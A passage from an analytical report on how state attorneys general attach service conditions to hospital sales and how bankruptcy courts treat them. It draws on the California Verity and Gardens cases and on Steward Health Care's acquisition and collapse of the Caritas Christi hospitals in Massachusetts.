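| Section 541(f) | A tax-exempt charity may transfer property to a non-charity only on the conditions that would apply outside bankruptcy | No |
| Section 1129(a)(16) | Transfers under a plan must follow state law on transfers by nonprofits | No |
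| 28 U.S.C. 959(b) | A debtor must operate its property according to state law | Yes, while it is operating |

The last column shows that three of the four provisions do not help the state when a for-profit owner goes bankrupt, as Prospect did. This gap is serious because the buyer in a conversion is usually a for-profit company. The state may still have some leverage because the next owner needs a hospital license. But the California cases below all involve nonprofit debtors, against which the state's arguments are strongest.

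### Gardens Regional and the closed hospital

Gardens Regional was a 137-bed nonprofit hospital in Hawaiian Gardens, near Los Angeles, that served many poor patients. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2016, and the court soon approved its sale to a for-profit company, Strategic Global Management, for about $19.5 million. In November the attorney general consented on condition that the buyer provide $2.25 million of charity care and about $860,000 of other community benefits every year for six years. The buyer also had to take on at least $2.4 million of the hospital's liability for a state fee.

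These conditions would have cost about $21 million, more than the hospital itself, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California's *Memorandum of Decision Finding That the Debtor Is Not Required to Obtain* (2017). That figure somewhat overstates the added cost, because Gardens had provided about $500,000 of charity care in 2015 and would presumably have continued to provide some. Even so, the state required four and a half times the 2015 level. The attorney general's office refused to reduce the requirement and later said it lacked the authority. Strategic withdrew, and the hospital closed by early February 2017.

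Gardens then tried to sell what was left, including its lease and its suspended license, to another company that planned to open a new hospital in the building. Judge Ernest Robles ruled that this sale did not need the attorney general's consent. California's review statute applied to a nonprofit that operates or controls a "health facility". Because the statute defined that term in the present tense, a closed hospital with no patients did not qualify.

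The attorney general warned that other nonprofits would close temporarily to avoid review. Robles found this far-fetched because closing had destroyed about $8 million of the hospital's value, even after he allowed for differences between the two sales. He was probably right about most hospitals. But an owner that could survive the closure would have reason to accept an $8 million loss to avoid conditions costing $21 million.

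California appears to have closed this gap. The version of the same statute that Robles quoted in December 2018 covered a facility "regardless of whether it is currently operating", words that were missing from the version he quoted in 2017.

In a part of the decision that has lasted longer, Robles held that the attorney general's claim to impose conditions was an "interest in property", because the charity care obligation arose from the assets that Gardens was selling. He relied on earlier cases about unemployment taxes and health benefits for retired coal miners, in which courts had treated statutory obligations as interests that a sale could remove.

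### Verity's sale to Santa Clara County

The larger dispute concerned six California hospitals that had belonged to the Daughters of Charity, a Catholic order. Prime Healthcare withdrew from a deal to buy them in 2015 because of the attorney general's conditions. Later that year BlueMountain Capital Management, an investment firm, accepted similar terms in a deal worth $100 million plus $160 million in loans, according to California Healthline's *Hospital Buyer Agrees to AG Conditions*. The hospitals remained nonprofits and became Verity Health System.

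O'Connor Hospital in San Jose was subject to 21 conditions and Saint Louise Regional Hospital in Gilroy to 22. The conditions included specified levels of emergency, intensive and cardiac care and were supposed to bind "any and all current and future owners".

Verity filed for bankruptcy on 31 August 2018. Its bankers contacted more than 170 possible buyers for O'Connor and Saint Louise, but only Santa Clara County was willing to bid. It offered $235 million, and its contract let it refuse any sale that left the conditions in place. The county argued that some of the conditions conflicted with its duties as a government. In November Attorney General Xavier Becerra agreed not to enforce five of them, covering charity care, community benefits, pensions and board membership, and kept negotiating over the rest.

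Becerra's office then made a serious mistake. On 14 December it told the court that he did not oppose the county's purchase "in light of the conditions" as he had clarified them. His lawyers had considered a footnote preserving their earlier objections but left it out. About ten minutes before the filing deadline, one of them told the county's lawyer by phone that the office meant to keep the conditions. The county's lawyer disagreed with that reading and remembered the call differently. At the hearing five days later, the office called its filing "inartfully drafted".

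Robles refused to consider the phone call. In the *Memorandum of Decision Overruling Objections of the California Attorney General* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California, 2018), he held that Becerra had waived his objection, and that it would be unfair to let him revive it after Verity and the county had relied on the filing. Although the waiver was enough to decide the matter, he also held that section 363(f)(1) allowed the sale.

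He first treated the conditions as an interest in property. The state had derived the required service levels from what the previous operator provided, so he described the conditions as "monetary obligations arising from the ownership of property".

Robles then asked whether state law allowed a sale without the conditions. The statute covered sales to for-profit companies and certain other private entities, but the county was a public body, so the attorney general had no power to review this sale. Becerra pointed to section 5926, which lets him enforce conditions "to the fullest extent provided by law". Robles replied that some other law had to make the conditions binding on a public buyer, and that Becerra had not found one. The clause about future owners did not help Becerra, because an attorney general cannot expand his own authority by writing a broader condition. Robles added that California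 counties already have a legal duty to provide care for poor residents.

This second step limits where the ruling applies. If the buyer had been a for-profit chain, the state would have had express power to review the sale, and Robles would have needed a different argument.

### Why the stay mattered

Becerra appealed and asked for a stay, an order pausing the sale during the appeal. Under section 363(m), a successful appeal does not undo a sale to a good-faith buyer unless the objector first obtained a stay. An attorney general who loses in bankruptcy court therefore has to seek one quickly.

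Robles refused the stay on 30 January 2019. He wrote that a stay "in all probability would reduce the availability of healthcare services", according to San Jose Inside's *Court Rejects Bid to Block Sale of O'Connor, St. Louise Hospitals*. One of California Attorney General Becerra's deputies had told the court that her office did not believe the warnings of closure. On the day of the ruling, the office complained in *Bankruptcy Should Not Be Used as a Means to Evade Responsibility* (2019) that the sale came without guarantees of existing protections and services.

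In February, federal district judge R. Gary Klausner also declined to halt the sale, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The sale closed on 28 February.

It is hard to know whether the county was bluffing. It wanted the hospitals, but it had said that Verity would be in breach of contract if the court did not remove the conditions by 2 January. If the judges had left the conditions in place and the county had withdrawn, the two hospitals would have closed because no other buyer was waiting, so the judges' caution was understandable.

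### The sale that failed, and St. Vincent

In May 2019 the court approved the sale of Verity's four remaining hospitals for $610 million to Strategic Global Management, the company that had withdrawn from the Gardens purchase. No one else had offered to buy all four. Attorney General Becerra consented in September, with conditions. In November Judge Robles found that the contract's requirements for closing had been met and that Strategic had to close by 5 December. It did not, and Verity ended the contract on 27 December.

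A buyer may not pay even after the legal obstacles to a sale are removed. The state's conditions may have influenced Strategic, but in the judge's view they no longer gave it a contractual reason to refuse to buy.

Verity then asked to close St. Vincent Medical Center in Los Angeles. When Verity filed for bankruptcy, the hospital had 23% of the system's patients but 60% of its operating losses. California law required 90 days' notice before a hospital closed its emergency department, but Verity planned to close St. Vincent's in three days. A nurses' union objected, citing 28 U.S.C. 959(b), which requires a debtor to operate according to state law.

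Robles overruled the objection in *Memorandum of Decision Granting Debtors' Emergency Motion* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California, 2020). He held that the duty applies only to an operating business, and that St. Vincent would stop being one as soon as it began to close. He also held that only the state's health department could enforce the notice rule.

On this reading, 959(b) gives the state very little help when a service promise matters most, because the duty ends once the hospital starts to close. But there was a practical reason to close quickly. The patient care ombudsman, a doctor the court had appointed to protect patients, testified that experienced staff would leave once they heard the news and that a slow closure would be dangerous.

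### The St. Francis settlement

Verity next sold its hospitals separately. AHMC bought the two Seton hospitals subject to conditions that ran until December 2025, and the state later sued AHMC to enforce them. The state can therefore sue to enforce conditions set during a bankruptcy sale. Prime Healthcare, which had refused the 2015 conditions, agreed to buy St. Francis Medical Center in Lynwood.

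In April 2020, Verity Health System asked Attorney General Becerra to skip a new review of St. Francis because he had set conditions for the hospital only seven months earlier (Verity Health System, 2020). Becerra set 21 conditions for Prime. Verity accepted most of them but challenged three, according to ABI. Those three would have required Prime to provide extra charity care, spend more on community benefits, and maintain an affiliation agreement. Verity asked Judge Robles to rule that the sale was free of these conditions and that Becerra had abused his discretion by imposing them.

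Robles granted the request on 12 August 2020. The next day, Prime and Becerra settled, partly to satisfy Prime's lenders. Prime committed to $9.35 million a year in charity care and $1,597,077 a year in community benefits, which it could pay for entirely with grants. The settlement dropped the affiliation requirement.

The settlement also led Robles to vacate his own ruling, so it has no legal force. He did so in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California's *Order Approving Stipulation Resolving Debtors' Emergency Motion* (2020), which treated the disputed conditions as an interest in property "solely and exclusively" for that sale. Verity Health System's *Stipulation Resolving Debtors' Emergency Motion* records that even then the attorney general did not concede that the conditions were such an interest.

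A debtor who cites the St. Francis order as proof that conditions are interests in property is therefore citing a compromise, which does not bind the state in other cases. The vacated ruling would have been more useful to debtors because the state clearly had the power to review a sale to Prime, a for-profit buyer. Lawyers can still borrow the ruling's reasoning, but other judges need not follow it.

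The earlier Gardens and Santa Clara decisions still stand, but they are weaker precedents than they appear. Robles issued both, and a bankruptcy judge's rulings do not bind other judges. A higher court dismissed the appeal in Gardens. In Santa Clara, Robles ruled on section 363(f) only as an alternative ground, after deciding that Becerra had given up his objection.

Becerra's settlement was sensible, even though it meant giving up the affiliation requirement. He got rid of a damaging ruling and kept the right to enforce the accepted conditions in state court. But the bankruptcy court kept exclusive authority over disputes about the order itself, so an owner that wanted to delay enforcement could argue that the state had sued in the wrong court.

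### Conditions by agreement at Beverly Hospital

Beverly Hospital, a 202-bed nonprofit in Montebello, east of Los Angeles, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. According to ABI, state conditions had hampered its earlier attempts to find a buyer. At an auction in June, American Healthcare Systems won the hospital business, while a separate company was to buy the real estate. American Healthcare had quickly negotiated conditions with the attorney general.

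That deal collapsed anyway. Beverly Community Hospital Association's *Debtors' Notice of Motion and Motion for Entry of an Order* (2023) explains that the parties could not finish the paperwork in time and that state officials indicated American Healthcare probably did not qualify for a state loan program. Beverly doubted that the buyer could keep the hospital running during the transition without the loan. It returned to an earlier bidder, Adventist Health White Memorial, which is part of a nonprofit system.

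Beverly's lawyers still asked for a sale free and clear under section 363(f), relying on all three of the tests described above. But the attorney general had already agreed to the sale, and on 14 August his office, Beverly and Adventist filed a settlement containing 23 conditions. The court approved it the next day, and Adventist took over on 7 September.

The enforcement terms in the California Attorney General's *Exhibit to [Proposed] Order Approving Joint Stipulation* (2023) are good. The attorney general can seek specific performance and recover his legal costs if he wins. He must sue in the Los Angeles Superior Court and does not need the bankruptcy court's permission, which avoids the possible confusion at St. Francis. Adventist must provide the information he needs and certify an annual report.

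The promises themselves are much weaker, and they last five years. Adventist must use "Commercially Reasonable" efforts to run an emergency department and a medical and surgical unit to support it, but it has sole discretion over other services. Under the settlement, reasonable efforts are those a similar hospital with comparable resources would make, and they do not require money from the parent system or any other outside source.

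If the emergency department loses money and the hospital has no cash of its own, Adventist could probably close the department without breaching the settlement, subject to the state's ordinary rules on closures. The state would have an efficient way to enforce the settlement, but the settlement might no longer require Adventist to keep the department open.

One of the better terms requires Adventist to reinvest the Montebello site's net revenue there for five years. Adventist can first recover expenses such as its initial investment, up to 15% of the site's gross revenue each year. At a hospital with $100 million in gross revenue, the owner could still take out $15 million a year before having to reinvest anything.

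The attorney general had little room to demand more, because a first buyer had already failed and the hospital was short of cash. Settlement has remained an option since. In February 2024 another California court, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District, approved agreed conditions for Madera Community Hospital (*Order Approving Joint Stipulation*, 2024).

### Regulation or a burden on the price?

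The state's best argument is that a condition regulates how someone runs a hospital, and that buying a hospital in bankruptcy does not exempt the buyer from regulation. A buyer cannot take a hospital free and clear of the fire code, even though compliance costs money and the duty comes with owning the building. Robles's description of monetary obligations arising from ownership seems to cover the fire code too, so that description cannot be the whole test.

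The cases he relied on also differ because they involved obligations that arose from past events. The unemployment tax rate depended on how many workers the old owner had laid off, and the coal company's debts arose from an old benefits program. A duty to run an emergency department next year concerns future care, so it looks less like an old debt that follows the property.

But fire codes apply to every hospital, while the attorney general writes conditions for one hospital, often based on its past service levels and after bargaining over the price. A buyer who has to provide unprofitable services will pay less, so the hospital's creditors recover less. They have some reason to complain if the state adds expensive duties after the bankruptcy has begun, as it did at Gardens.

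Existing conditions are easier to defend against this complaint than new ones. A lender that accepted public conditions in 2015 was never entitled to the price the hospital would bring without them, so removing them in 2018 would give that lender more than it bargained for. This argument applies less clearly to suppliers, who presumably never read the conditions. A judge who took it seriously would protect existing conditions more than new ones, but the Santa Clara ruling removed existing ones.

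Conditions that are easy to monitor can also be easier to remove in bankruptcy. A minimum of $2 million a year in charity care is easy to check, but a debtor can argue that it is a debt, and that a court could make the state accept a payment in its place under section 363(f)(5). A duty to keep a trauma center open is harder to replace with a payment. An enforcer probably needs both kinds of condition, and should describe the dollar minimum as a measure of the care required, not as a sum owed to the state.

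The most effective response to the Santa Clara ruling is legislation. Section 363(f)(1) depends on what other law permits, and Robles emphasized that California had no provision binding a public buyer to earlier conditions. A statute could expressly bind every later operator, public or private. A debtor could still try the other tests in section 363(f), but it would lose the argument that worked in 2018. The statute could also let the attorney general reduce conditions that would prevent a rescue, which is worth including because the Gardens buyer withdrew after the state refused to relax its conditions.

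### What a drafter can do

The safest protection is money that the owner does not control. If the money is in escrow, the bankruptcy estate generally gets only the owner's right to have it returned, so the contract should make that right depend on full compliance. The escrow account must be separate from the owner's own accounts. If the owner only promises to keep $20 million in its own bank account, other creditors can reach it. If the owner adds money to an escrow shortly before filing for bankruptcy, its creditors may have grounds to reclaim the payment.

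An alternative is a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the state if the state presents certain documents. The bank pays from its own funds, so the automatic stay normally does not block the payment. Because letters of credit expire, the contract should let the state draw the full amount if the owner has not renewed the letter 30 days before it runs out. The bank will want fees and collateral, which a financially weak owner may struggle to provide.

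The state can ask a solvent affiliate, such as the parent company or an investor, to guarantee the conditions. The automatic stay usually protects only the companies that filed for bankruptcy, so the state can still pursue the guarantor. The Supreme Court strengthened the state's position in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), which held that a Chapter 11 plan cannot eliminate claims against parties that have not filed unless the claimants consent.

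A guarantee is much less useful if the guarantor fails at the same time as the owner. Verity's parent company filed for bankruptcy together with its hospitals, foundations and other subsidiaries, a total of seventeen entities. The guarantee should require the guarantor to keep a minimum net worth, and to provide an escrow or a letter of credit if its net worth falls below that level. At Beverly, by contrast, the attorney general accepted a deal in which Adventist's parent owed no financial support.

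Recorded restrictions on the land cost little, and they can bind a landlord who buys the buildings in a sale-leaseback and never enters bankruptcy. They would also have mattered at Beverly if the hospital business and the real estate had gone to separate buyers. But a recorded restriction is clearly an interest in property, so the state gives up its argument that section 363(f) does not apply. The debtor would still have to meet one of that section's tests to sell the land free of the restriction. State law normally does not let an owner do this, so the debtor would probably argue that the state could be compelled to accept money instead.

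The state could anticipate that argument by recording a mortgage that secures a fixed payment if the hospital closes early. If a court then allowed a sale free and clear, the state would normally have a claim on the proceeds, after any earlier mortgages. Suppose the land sells for $40 million, an earlier lender is owed $30 million, and the state's mortgage secures $20 million. The state would get $10 million, before the costs of the sale, to spend on care elsewhere. It would have to claim the remaining $10 million alongside the unsecured creditors.

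## Steward Health Care and the Caritas Christi hospitals

Steward Health Care's promises to keep its Massachusetts hospitals open had already expired when it filed for bankruptcy in May 2024, so it didn't need a judge to remove them. Steward had bought six of those hospitals in 2010 from Caritas Christi, a Catholic nonprofit system. The state's attorney general monitored the six hospitals for five years and found that Steward kept almost every promise it had made about them. Less than a year after the monitoring period ended, Steward sold the hospitals' land and buildings.

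### Caritas Christi in 2010

Caritas had about 12,000 employees and modest operating results, but it could not pay for its buildings or its pensions. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Statement of the Attorney General as to the Caritas Christi Transaction* (2010) reports that Caritas had limited capital spending to emergencies and stopped contributing to its main pension plan, which required $25 million a year. The plan was a church plan without federal insurance, so if it ran out of money, many of the 13,000 current and former employees relying on Caritas pensions could have lost part of them. Consultants projected in 2009 that Caritas would run out of cash within about three years.

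Two national Catholic systems looked at Caritas in 2007 and declined. Vanguard, a for-profit chain, signed a letter of intent in 2009, but the talks failed over the pensions and how long Vanguard would have to keep the hospitals before selling them. Caritas's bankers then approached five private equity firms. One of them, Cerberus Capital Management, accepted Caritas's terms on both points and set up Steward to buy the system. Ralph de la Torre, Caritas's chief executive, stayed on to run it.

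Steward paid the price of about $495 million by settling Caritas's debts and taking over its pensions and other liabilities, which left no large sum for a successor foundation. Some residents wanted Steward to pay for community foundations too. Attorney General Martha Coakley refused to require this, partly because the law allowed the sale only if Caritas could not realistically continue as a charity, and a large surplus would have suggested that it could. Her decision was consistent, but it left no local charity with the money or the duty to monitor Steward. Because Caritas was winding down, enforcement fell to the attorney general.

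### What Coakley obtained

The sale closed on 6 November 2010. These were the main commitments:

| Steward's commitment | Length | End |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all six hospitals open, along with their inpatient psychiatric and detoxification beds | Three years, plus two more with an exit for hospitals that lost money | November 2015 |
| Spend or commit $400 million on the system, or give any shortfall to charity | Four years | November 2014 |
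| Take over the pension obligations | No end date | None |
| Not sell the system, go public, or sell a majority stake in a hospital or substantially all of its assets | Three years | November 2013 |
| Not borrow money to pay dividends | Three years | November 2013 |
| Keep community benefit programs at about their 2009 level | At least three years | End of 2012, by the attorney general's count |
| Follow Caritas's charity care policies | No end date in the statement | None |
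| Cooperate with monitoring and pay $1.5 million towards it | Five years | November 2015 |

Coakley had extended the promise to keep hospitals open by two years. To get out of the promise for a hospital, Steward had to show two consecutive years of losses there, complete an 18-month review and give six months' notice.

Members of the public had asked for a promise lasting five to ten years. Coakley answered that a promise covering all six hospitals could endanger the whole system for the sake of one or two, and that a buyer would want concessions in return for a longer promise. She also argued that she had no basis for stricter limits on a for-profit owner, since the Massachusetts hospitals that had closed in the previous twenty years were all public or nonprofit. This last argument is the weakest, because a nonprofit cannot sell its hospitals and distribute the money to investors.

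The legal remedies were good on paper. In the draft enforcement agreement, Steward accepted that damages would be inadequate and that the attorney general could seek specific performance. Nine companies guaranteed Steward's promises, but all were Steward affiliates. Coakley acknowledged that Cerberus had "no direct legal obligation to support Steward", but she expected it to protect its investment.

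The financial limits were narrow as well as short. Steward could not borrow to pay dividends, but the list did not limit rent, total debt or dividends paid from other money. It also did not require Steward to keep a minimum amount of cash.

### Quincy Medical Center

Steward bought Quincy Medical Center, south of Boston, out of bankruptcy in a separate deal that closed on 1 October 2011. It promised to run an acute care hospital in Quincy for ten years. If the hospital kept losing money, the contract would in effect have let Steward close it in about October 2018.

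Steward closed Quincy Medical Center on 26 December 2014, after owning it for just over three years. It had announced the closure on 6 November, although state law required 90 days' notice to the health department. Becker's Hospital Review's *Steward's closure of Quincy Medical Center may violate agreement* reports that Steward had promised 18 months' notice in its contract.

Steward had kept its promise to invest in Quincy. It reported $81 million of capital spending and commitments there, including a $38 million payment to the old owner's creditors that probably should not have counted. Even without that payment, the total was well above the $34 million Steward had promised to invest over five years. Quincy still lost $39 million from operations in its last year, and admissions had fallen by 27% since 2010.

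Coakley settled on 14 January 2015, a week before she left office. She waived the ten-year promise, and Steward agreed to keep a satellite emergency department in Quincy until at least the end of 2016 and to provide urgent care, primary care and transport to other clinics until October 2018. The settlement included no penalty for closing the hospital, according to The Boston Globe's *MA attorney general requires Steward to maintain Quincy emergency room* (2015). Steward faced fines of up to $30,000 a month if it closed the emergency department before the end of 2015. The whole hospital had been losing about $3 million a month, though the emergency department alone presumably lost less.

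Coakley had few good options by then. Quincy had already closed, and a judge would have been reluctant to order Steward to reopen it. Steward had only $13 million in cash, so a large payment could have hurt its other hospitals. But the waiver was valuable to Steward, which would have lost almost $150 million more if Quincy had stayed open until October 2018 and kept losing $39 million a year. In return, Coakley could have asked for something that required no immediate cash, such as a longer promise to keep Carney Hospital open or a limit on selling the hospitals' land.

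### What the monitoring found

The attorney general's office published monitoring reports in January 2013 and on 30 December 2015. The second, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Reports on Steward Health Care System* (2015), came out under Coakley's successor, Maura Healey, and found that Steward had complied with its Caritas commitments. All six hospitals were open and had kept their psychiatric beds. By 5 November 2014, one day before the deadline, Steward reported that it had spent or committed $423 million of capital, against the required $400 million.

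The report also found that prices had stayed low to moderate and that the main pension plan now had federal insurance. That gain for Caritas's retirees did not depend on Steward's survival. In 2010 people had worried about closures, price increases and a quick sale of the system's assets. The report concluded that "the most dire of these concerns have not come to pass".

The financial chapter of the same report is much gloomier:

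| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net loss | $33 million | $52 million | $78 million |
| Cash at year end | $52 million | $37 million | $13 million |
| Days of expenses the cash would cover | 10 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Long-term debt | $326 million | $408 million | $413 million |
| Assets minus liabilities | $21 million | $64 million | –$185 million |
| Pension shortfall | $364 million | $219 million | $369 million |

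Changes in pension assumptions explain much of the swing in the fifth row, but the losses and the shrinking cash are harder to explain. Caritas had enough cash for 73 days in September 2009, when its advisers already considered it too weak to survive. Comparing that with Steward's two days is somewhat unfair, because for-profit companies usually hold less cash and Steward also had a bank credit line, but two days is still very little for a company with $1.8 billion in annual revenue.

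Cerberus had invested $245.9 million at the start and nothing since. Steward borrowed to cover its losses and capital spending, so the promise to invest $400 million probably added to its debts. Steward also raised cash by selling or leasing assets. In 2012 it got $100 million from a deal involving its medical office buildings. In 2014 it sold its laboratory business for about $35 million and agreed to a $23.4 million sale-leaseback of New England Sinai, a long-term care hospital.

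The monitors found no significant payments to Cerberus up to that point. But in 2013, when Steward lost $52 million, it lent $30.9 million to some of its executives. They could repay the loans by returning shares that Steward had awarded them as incentive pay. The limit on borrowing to pay dividends did not cover these loans because they were not dividends.

Steward had also moved expenses from the hospitals to its parent company, which partly explains why the hospitals as a group went from an operating loss of $18 million in 2013 to a profit of $14 million in 2014. An owner with this much discretion over where to record expenses can make a hospital look profitable or unprofitable, which is a problem for a condition that allows closure after two years of losses. Steward does not seem to have abused that condition. Carney lost between $9 million and $10 million in each of the three years,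 and Steward kept it open.

None of these financial results breached a commitment, so the attorney general could only report them. By the time the attorney general published the figures, they were a year old, and the promise to keep the Caritas hospitals open had expired 54 days earlier.

### The missing accounts

Steward gave its accounts to the attorney general but did not file them on time with the state's health data agency. Its 2014 accounts were due in April 2015 and were still missing at the end of December. The Dorchester Reporter's *Quincy losses spread across Steward's eight-hospital system* noted that the agency's September 2015 report on 51 hospitals lacked Steward's results. The attorney general mentioned the missing accounts in a footnote but still found Steward in compliance with its promise to cooperate with her office.

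That was defensible, since the promise concerned her own inquiries. But when the monitoring ended, the state lost its easiest way to see Steward's finances. Steward withheld its systemwide accounts for years and fought the filing requirement in court. A judge ruled against it in 2023, and Steward, by then close to collapse, appealed. A condition requiring Steward to publish audited accounts every year, with no end date, would have cost it very little.

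### The sale to Medical Properties Trust

In September 2016 Steward announced a $1.25 billion deal with Medical Properties Trust, the landlord that later bought Prospect's hospital buildings. The deal included $1.2 billion for real estate and $50 million for a small stake in Steward. According to Goodwin's *Medical Properties Trust Invests $1.25 Billion in Massachusetts Hospital Portfolio* (2016), the landlord bought the real estate of five hospitals and made mortgage loans on four others.

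Those nine were apparently all the acute care hospitals Steward had left, so they would have included Morton Hospital in Taunton. When Steward bought Morton in 2011, it promised to maintain an acute care hospital there for ten years. That promise still had five years to run, but it evidently did not prevent the deal.

The headline of Steward Health Care's *Steward Receives $1.25 Billion Investment from Medical Properties Trust* (2016) states that the deal "Returns Initial Investment", so Cerberus presumably received at least the $245.9 million it had put in. Medical Properties Trust (2016) reports that Steward's managers and Cerberus affiliates also agreed to buy about 10.3 million of its shares, so they stood to gain from the rent the hospitals paid it.

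Steward had some good reasons to want the money. Starting in 2016, it had to make up the shortfall in the main Caritas pension plan over seven years. Spreading the whole $369 million pension shortfall over that period would cost about $53 million a year before interest, four times the cash Steward held at the end of 2014. Steward needed money, and Cerberus had no duty to provide it.

But if the landlord wanted an 8% annual return on its $1.2 billion, for example, Steward would owe $96 million a year in rent and mortgage interest. The interest saved by repaying bank loans would offset only part of that. In 2021 the landlord agreed to sell a half interest in eight of the hospitals in a deal that valued them at $1.78 billion, 48% more than it had invested (Goodwin 2021). Steward rented the hospitals under a 20-year lease that also made it responsible for taxes, insurance and repairs.

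The landlord also financed Steward's expansion. In 2017 it agreed to put $1.4 billion into the hospitals of IASIS Healthcare, which was merging with Steward, according to GlobeSt (2017). In August 2021 it paid $900 million for five South Florida hospitals that Steward would run, as S&P Global (2021) reported.

In 2020 Cerberus transferred its stake to a group of Steward doctors led by de la Torre in exchange for a note worth about $350 million. The landlord lent the doctors most of the money to pay off the note. Press estimates put Cerberus's total profit at about $800 million. In 2021 Steward paid its new owners a $111 million dividend.

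The law that covered the 2010 sale applied only when a nonprofit sold a hospital, so it gave the attorney general no power to review these later deals. Massachusetts did not substantially widen its oversight until 2025.

### Bankruptcy and closures

Steward filed for bankruptcy in Houston on 6 May 2024, with 31 hospitals in eight states and about $9 billion in liabilities. In July it announced that it would close Carney and Nashoba Valley Medical Center at the end of August because it had no acceptable buyers for them. Patients and staff got about five weeks' notice, although state rules called for 120 days. The bankruptcy judge let the closures go ahead.

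Only Carney had been part of the Caritas sale. Steward had bought Nashoba Valley in 2011 from a for-profit company, so the attorney general had not reviewed that purchase and there was no promise to keep the hospital open. A clause in the Caritas deal extended some charity care and community benefit duties to hospitals Steward bought later, but not the ban on closures.

| Hospital | How Steward got it | What happened |
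|---|---|---|
| Carney | Caritas, 2010 | Closed August 2024 |
| Norwood | Caritas, 2010 | Flooded in June 2020 and never reopened under Steward |
| St. Elizabeth's | Caritas, 2010 | Boston Medical Center took over |
| Good Samaritan | Caritas, 2010 | Boston Medical Center took over |
| St. Anne's | Caritas, 2010 | Brown University Health took over |
| Holy Family | Caritas, 2010 | Lawrence General Hospital took over |
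| Morton | Nonprofit, 2011 | Brown University Health took over |
| Quincy | Nonprofit in bankruptcy, 2011 | Closed December 2014 |
| Nashoba Valley | For-profit company, 2011 | Closed August 2024 |

Lawrence General also took over Merrimack Valley Hospital in Haverhill, which Steward had merged into Holy Family in 2014. All the new operators are nonprofits.

Healey, by then governor, promised them about $417 million of support over three years, some of which the state expected to recover from the federal government. That is about as much as the $400 million Steward had promised to invest in the Caritas system. The state also had to take the St. Elizabeth's property, which a charity had owned before 2010, by eminent domain (compulsory purchase) because it could not agree on terms with the investors who controlled it.

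### Lawsuits and inquiries

Steward's new management sued de la Torre and other former executives in July 2025, alleging that they had enriched themselves while the company was insolvent, including through the 2021 dividend. De la Torre has denied wrongdoing. If the suit succeeds, the money will go to Steward's creditors and will not be used to reopen Carney.

The U.S. Senate referred de la Torre for possible prosecution in 2024, after he defied a subpoena. Nearly two years later, Senators Bill Cassidy and Bernie Sanders asked the Justice Department what had become of the referral, according to *Cassidy, Sanders press DOJ on former Steward CEO's contempt referral* (Mukherjee, 2026). In December 2026, *Arrest warrant issued for de la Torre in Malta* (Sullivan, 2026) reported that he faced charges in a Maltese bribery case. Steward had also run hospitals in Malta.

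Much of the public anger concerns de la Torre's spending. *Aided and Abetted* (Murphy, 2026), a report by a U.S. senator who wants to ban private equity from owning hospitals, lists a $40 million yacht and two private jets worth $95 million. Daviau (2026), in *Steward's collapse left patients and health care workers exposed*, called for Massachusetts to hold Steward's leaders accountable but also blamed failures that went beyond one company. The 2010 conditions are one such failure, because Steward could comply with nearly all of them while running out of money.

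### Were the conditions too short?

The conditions appear to have worked while they lasted. All six Caritas hospitals, including Carney, stayed open for the full five years, and Steward made the promised investments. Cerberus took out no significant money before the monitoring ended, then recovered its investment within a year.

The dates fit this explanation imperfectly. The limits on selling hospitals and on borrowing to pay dividends ended in November 2013, almost three years before the sale to Medical Properties Trust. Cerberus may have waited because of the monitoring, or because it had not received a good enough offer. A ten-year term on paper was also not sufficient, since Steward closed Quincy after three years and apparently included Morton in the property deal after five.

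The other explanation, that the conditions never dealt with the owner's finances, is slightly overstated, since Coakley did obtain the pension commitment and the three-year limits. But while the promise to keep the hospitals open was still in force, Steward's debts exceeded its assets and it was down to two days of cash. Extending that promise to 2025 would not have given Steward the money to keep it. It would probably have led to more settlements like the one over Quincy, or to more broken promises in the bankruptcy.

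A longer limit on asset sales would have been more useful. If Steward had needed the attorney general's consent to sell hospital land until 2020, Healey could have demanded that part of the $1.25 billion go into escrow for the hospitals, much as Rhode Island did with Prospect's owners in 2021. The wording would also have had to change, because the 2010 limit covered a sale of "all or substantially all of the assets" of a hospital, and Steward could have argued that land and buildings alone did not qualify. The limit on dividends would have had to cover those paid with money from asset sales as well as those paid with borrowed money.

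Coakley might not have been able to get a consent requirement. Vanguard had already withdrawn, partly over a limit on resale, and no other buyer was offering to take on the pensions. Cerberus might have accepted the requirement more readily than a longer ban, because it could still have sold the land if it left the hospitals enough money.

### Would the hospitals have closed without the sale?

Steward's defenders can point out that Caritas was failing in 2010 and that no one else wanted the whole system. Coakley's office expected at least one hospital to close without the sale, and it estimated the system's debts, pension shortfall and overdue building work at almost $1 billion, more than the state's nonprofits could afford. Carney stayed open for almost fourteen years after the sale, so a patient who used it in 2015 was probably better off because of the deal. The retirees' pensions also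 gained federal insurance.

It is harder to know what would have happened next. The state might have let one or two hospitals close and found nonprofit owners for the others, as it did in 2024. That could have required a large subsidy in 2010, during a recession, which the state might have refused to pay. But the new owners would have received hospitals that still owned their land and weren't burdened by years of rent and unpaid bills.

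The defense is therefore fairly convincing on Coakley's decision to allow the sale. It does much less to justify the payments after 2015, when Steward already had several years of losses and an underfunded pension plan. The danger in 2010 that hospitals would close was a reason to accept a for-profit buyer, but also to make sure that the buyer left enough money in the hospitals to keep them running.

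## When conditions expire, are amended or are waived

Steward could sell its hospitals' land in 2016 partly because the limit on selling assets had expired in 2013. Many conditions expire on a date the state agreed to before closing, but some end or weaken sooner. A clause may release the owner after a period of losses. The state may amend a condition, or waive it, as Massachusetts did after Quincy Medical Center closed. Officials may leave a breach alone for so long that nobody can repair it. A hospital may also pass to an owner the conditions do not bind, as when Santa Clara County bought two hospitals from Verity.

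### Five years, ten years or no end date

California's policy is to require acute care hospitals to provide minimum charity care and essential services for at least five years, though the attorney general may depart from it. At Madera Community Hospital in 2022, the buyer only had to use "commercially reasonable best efforts" to maintain services for five years, The Madera Tribune reported. When BlueMountain took over the Daughters of Charity hospitals in 2015, the state required it to keep five of the six open for ten years, according to Word & Brown's *California Attorney General Grants Conditional Approval for Daughters of Charity Hospital Deal* (2015).

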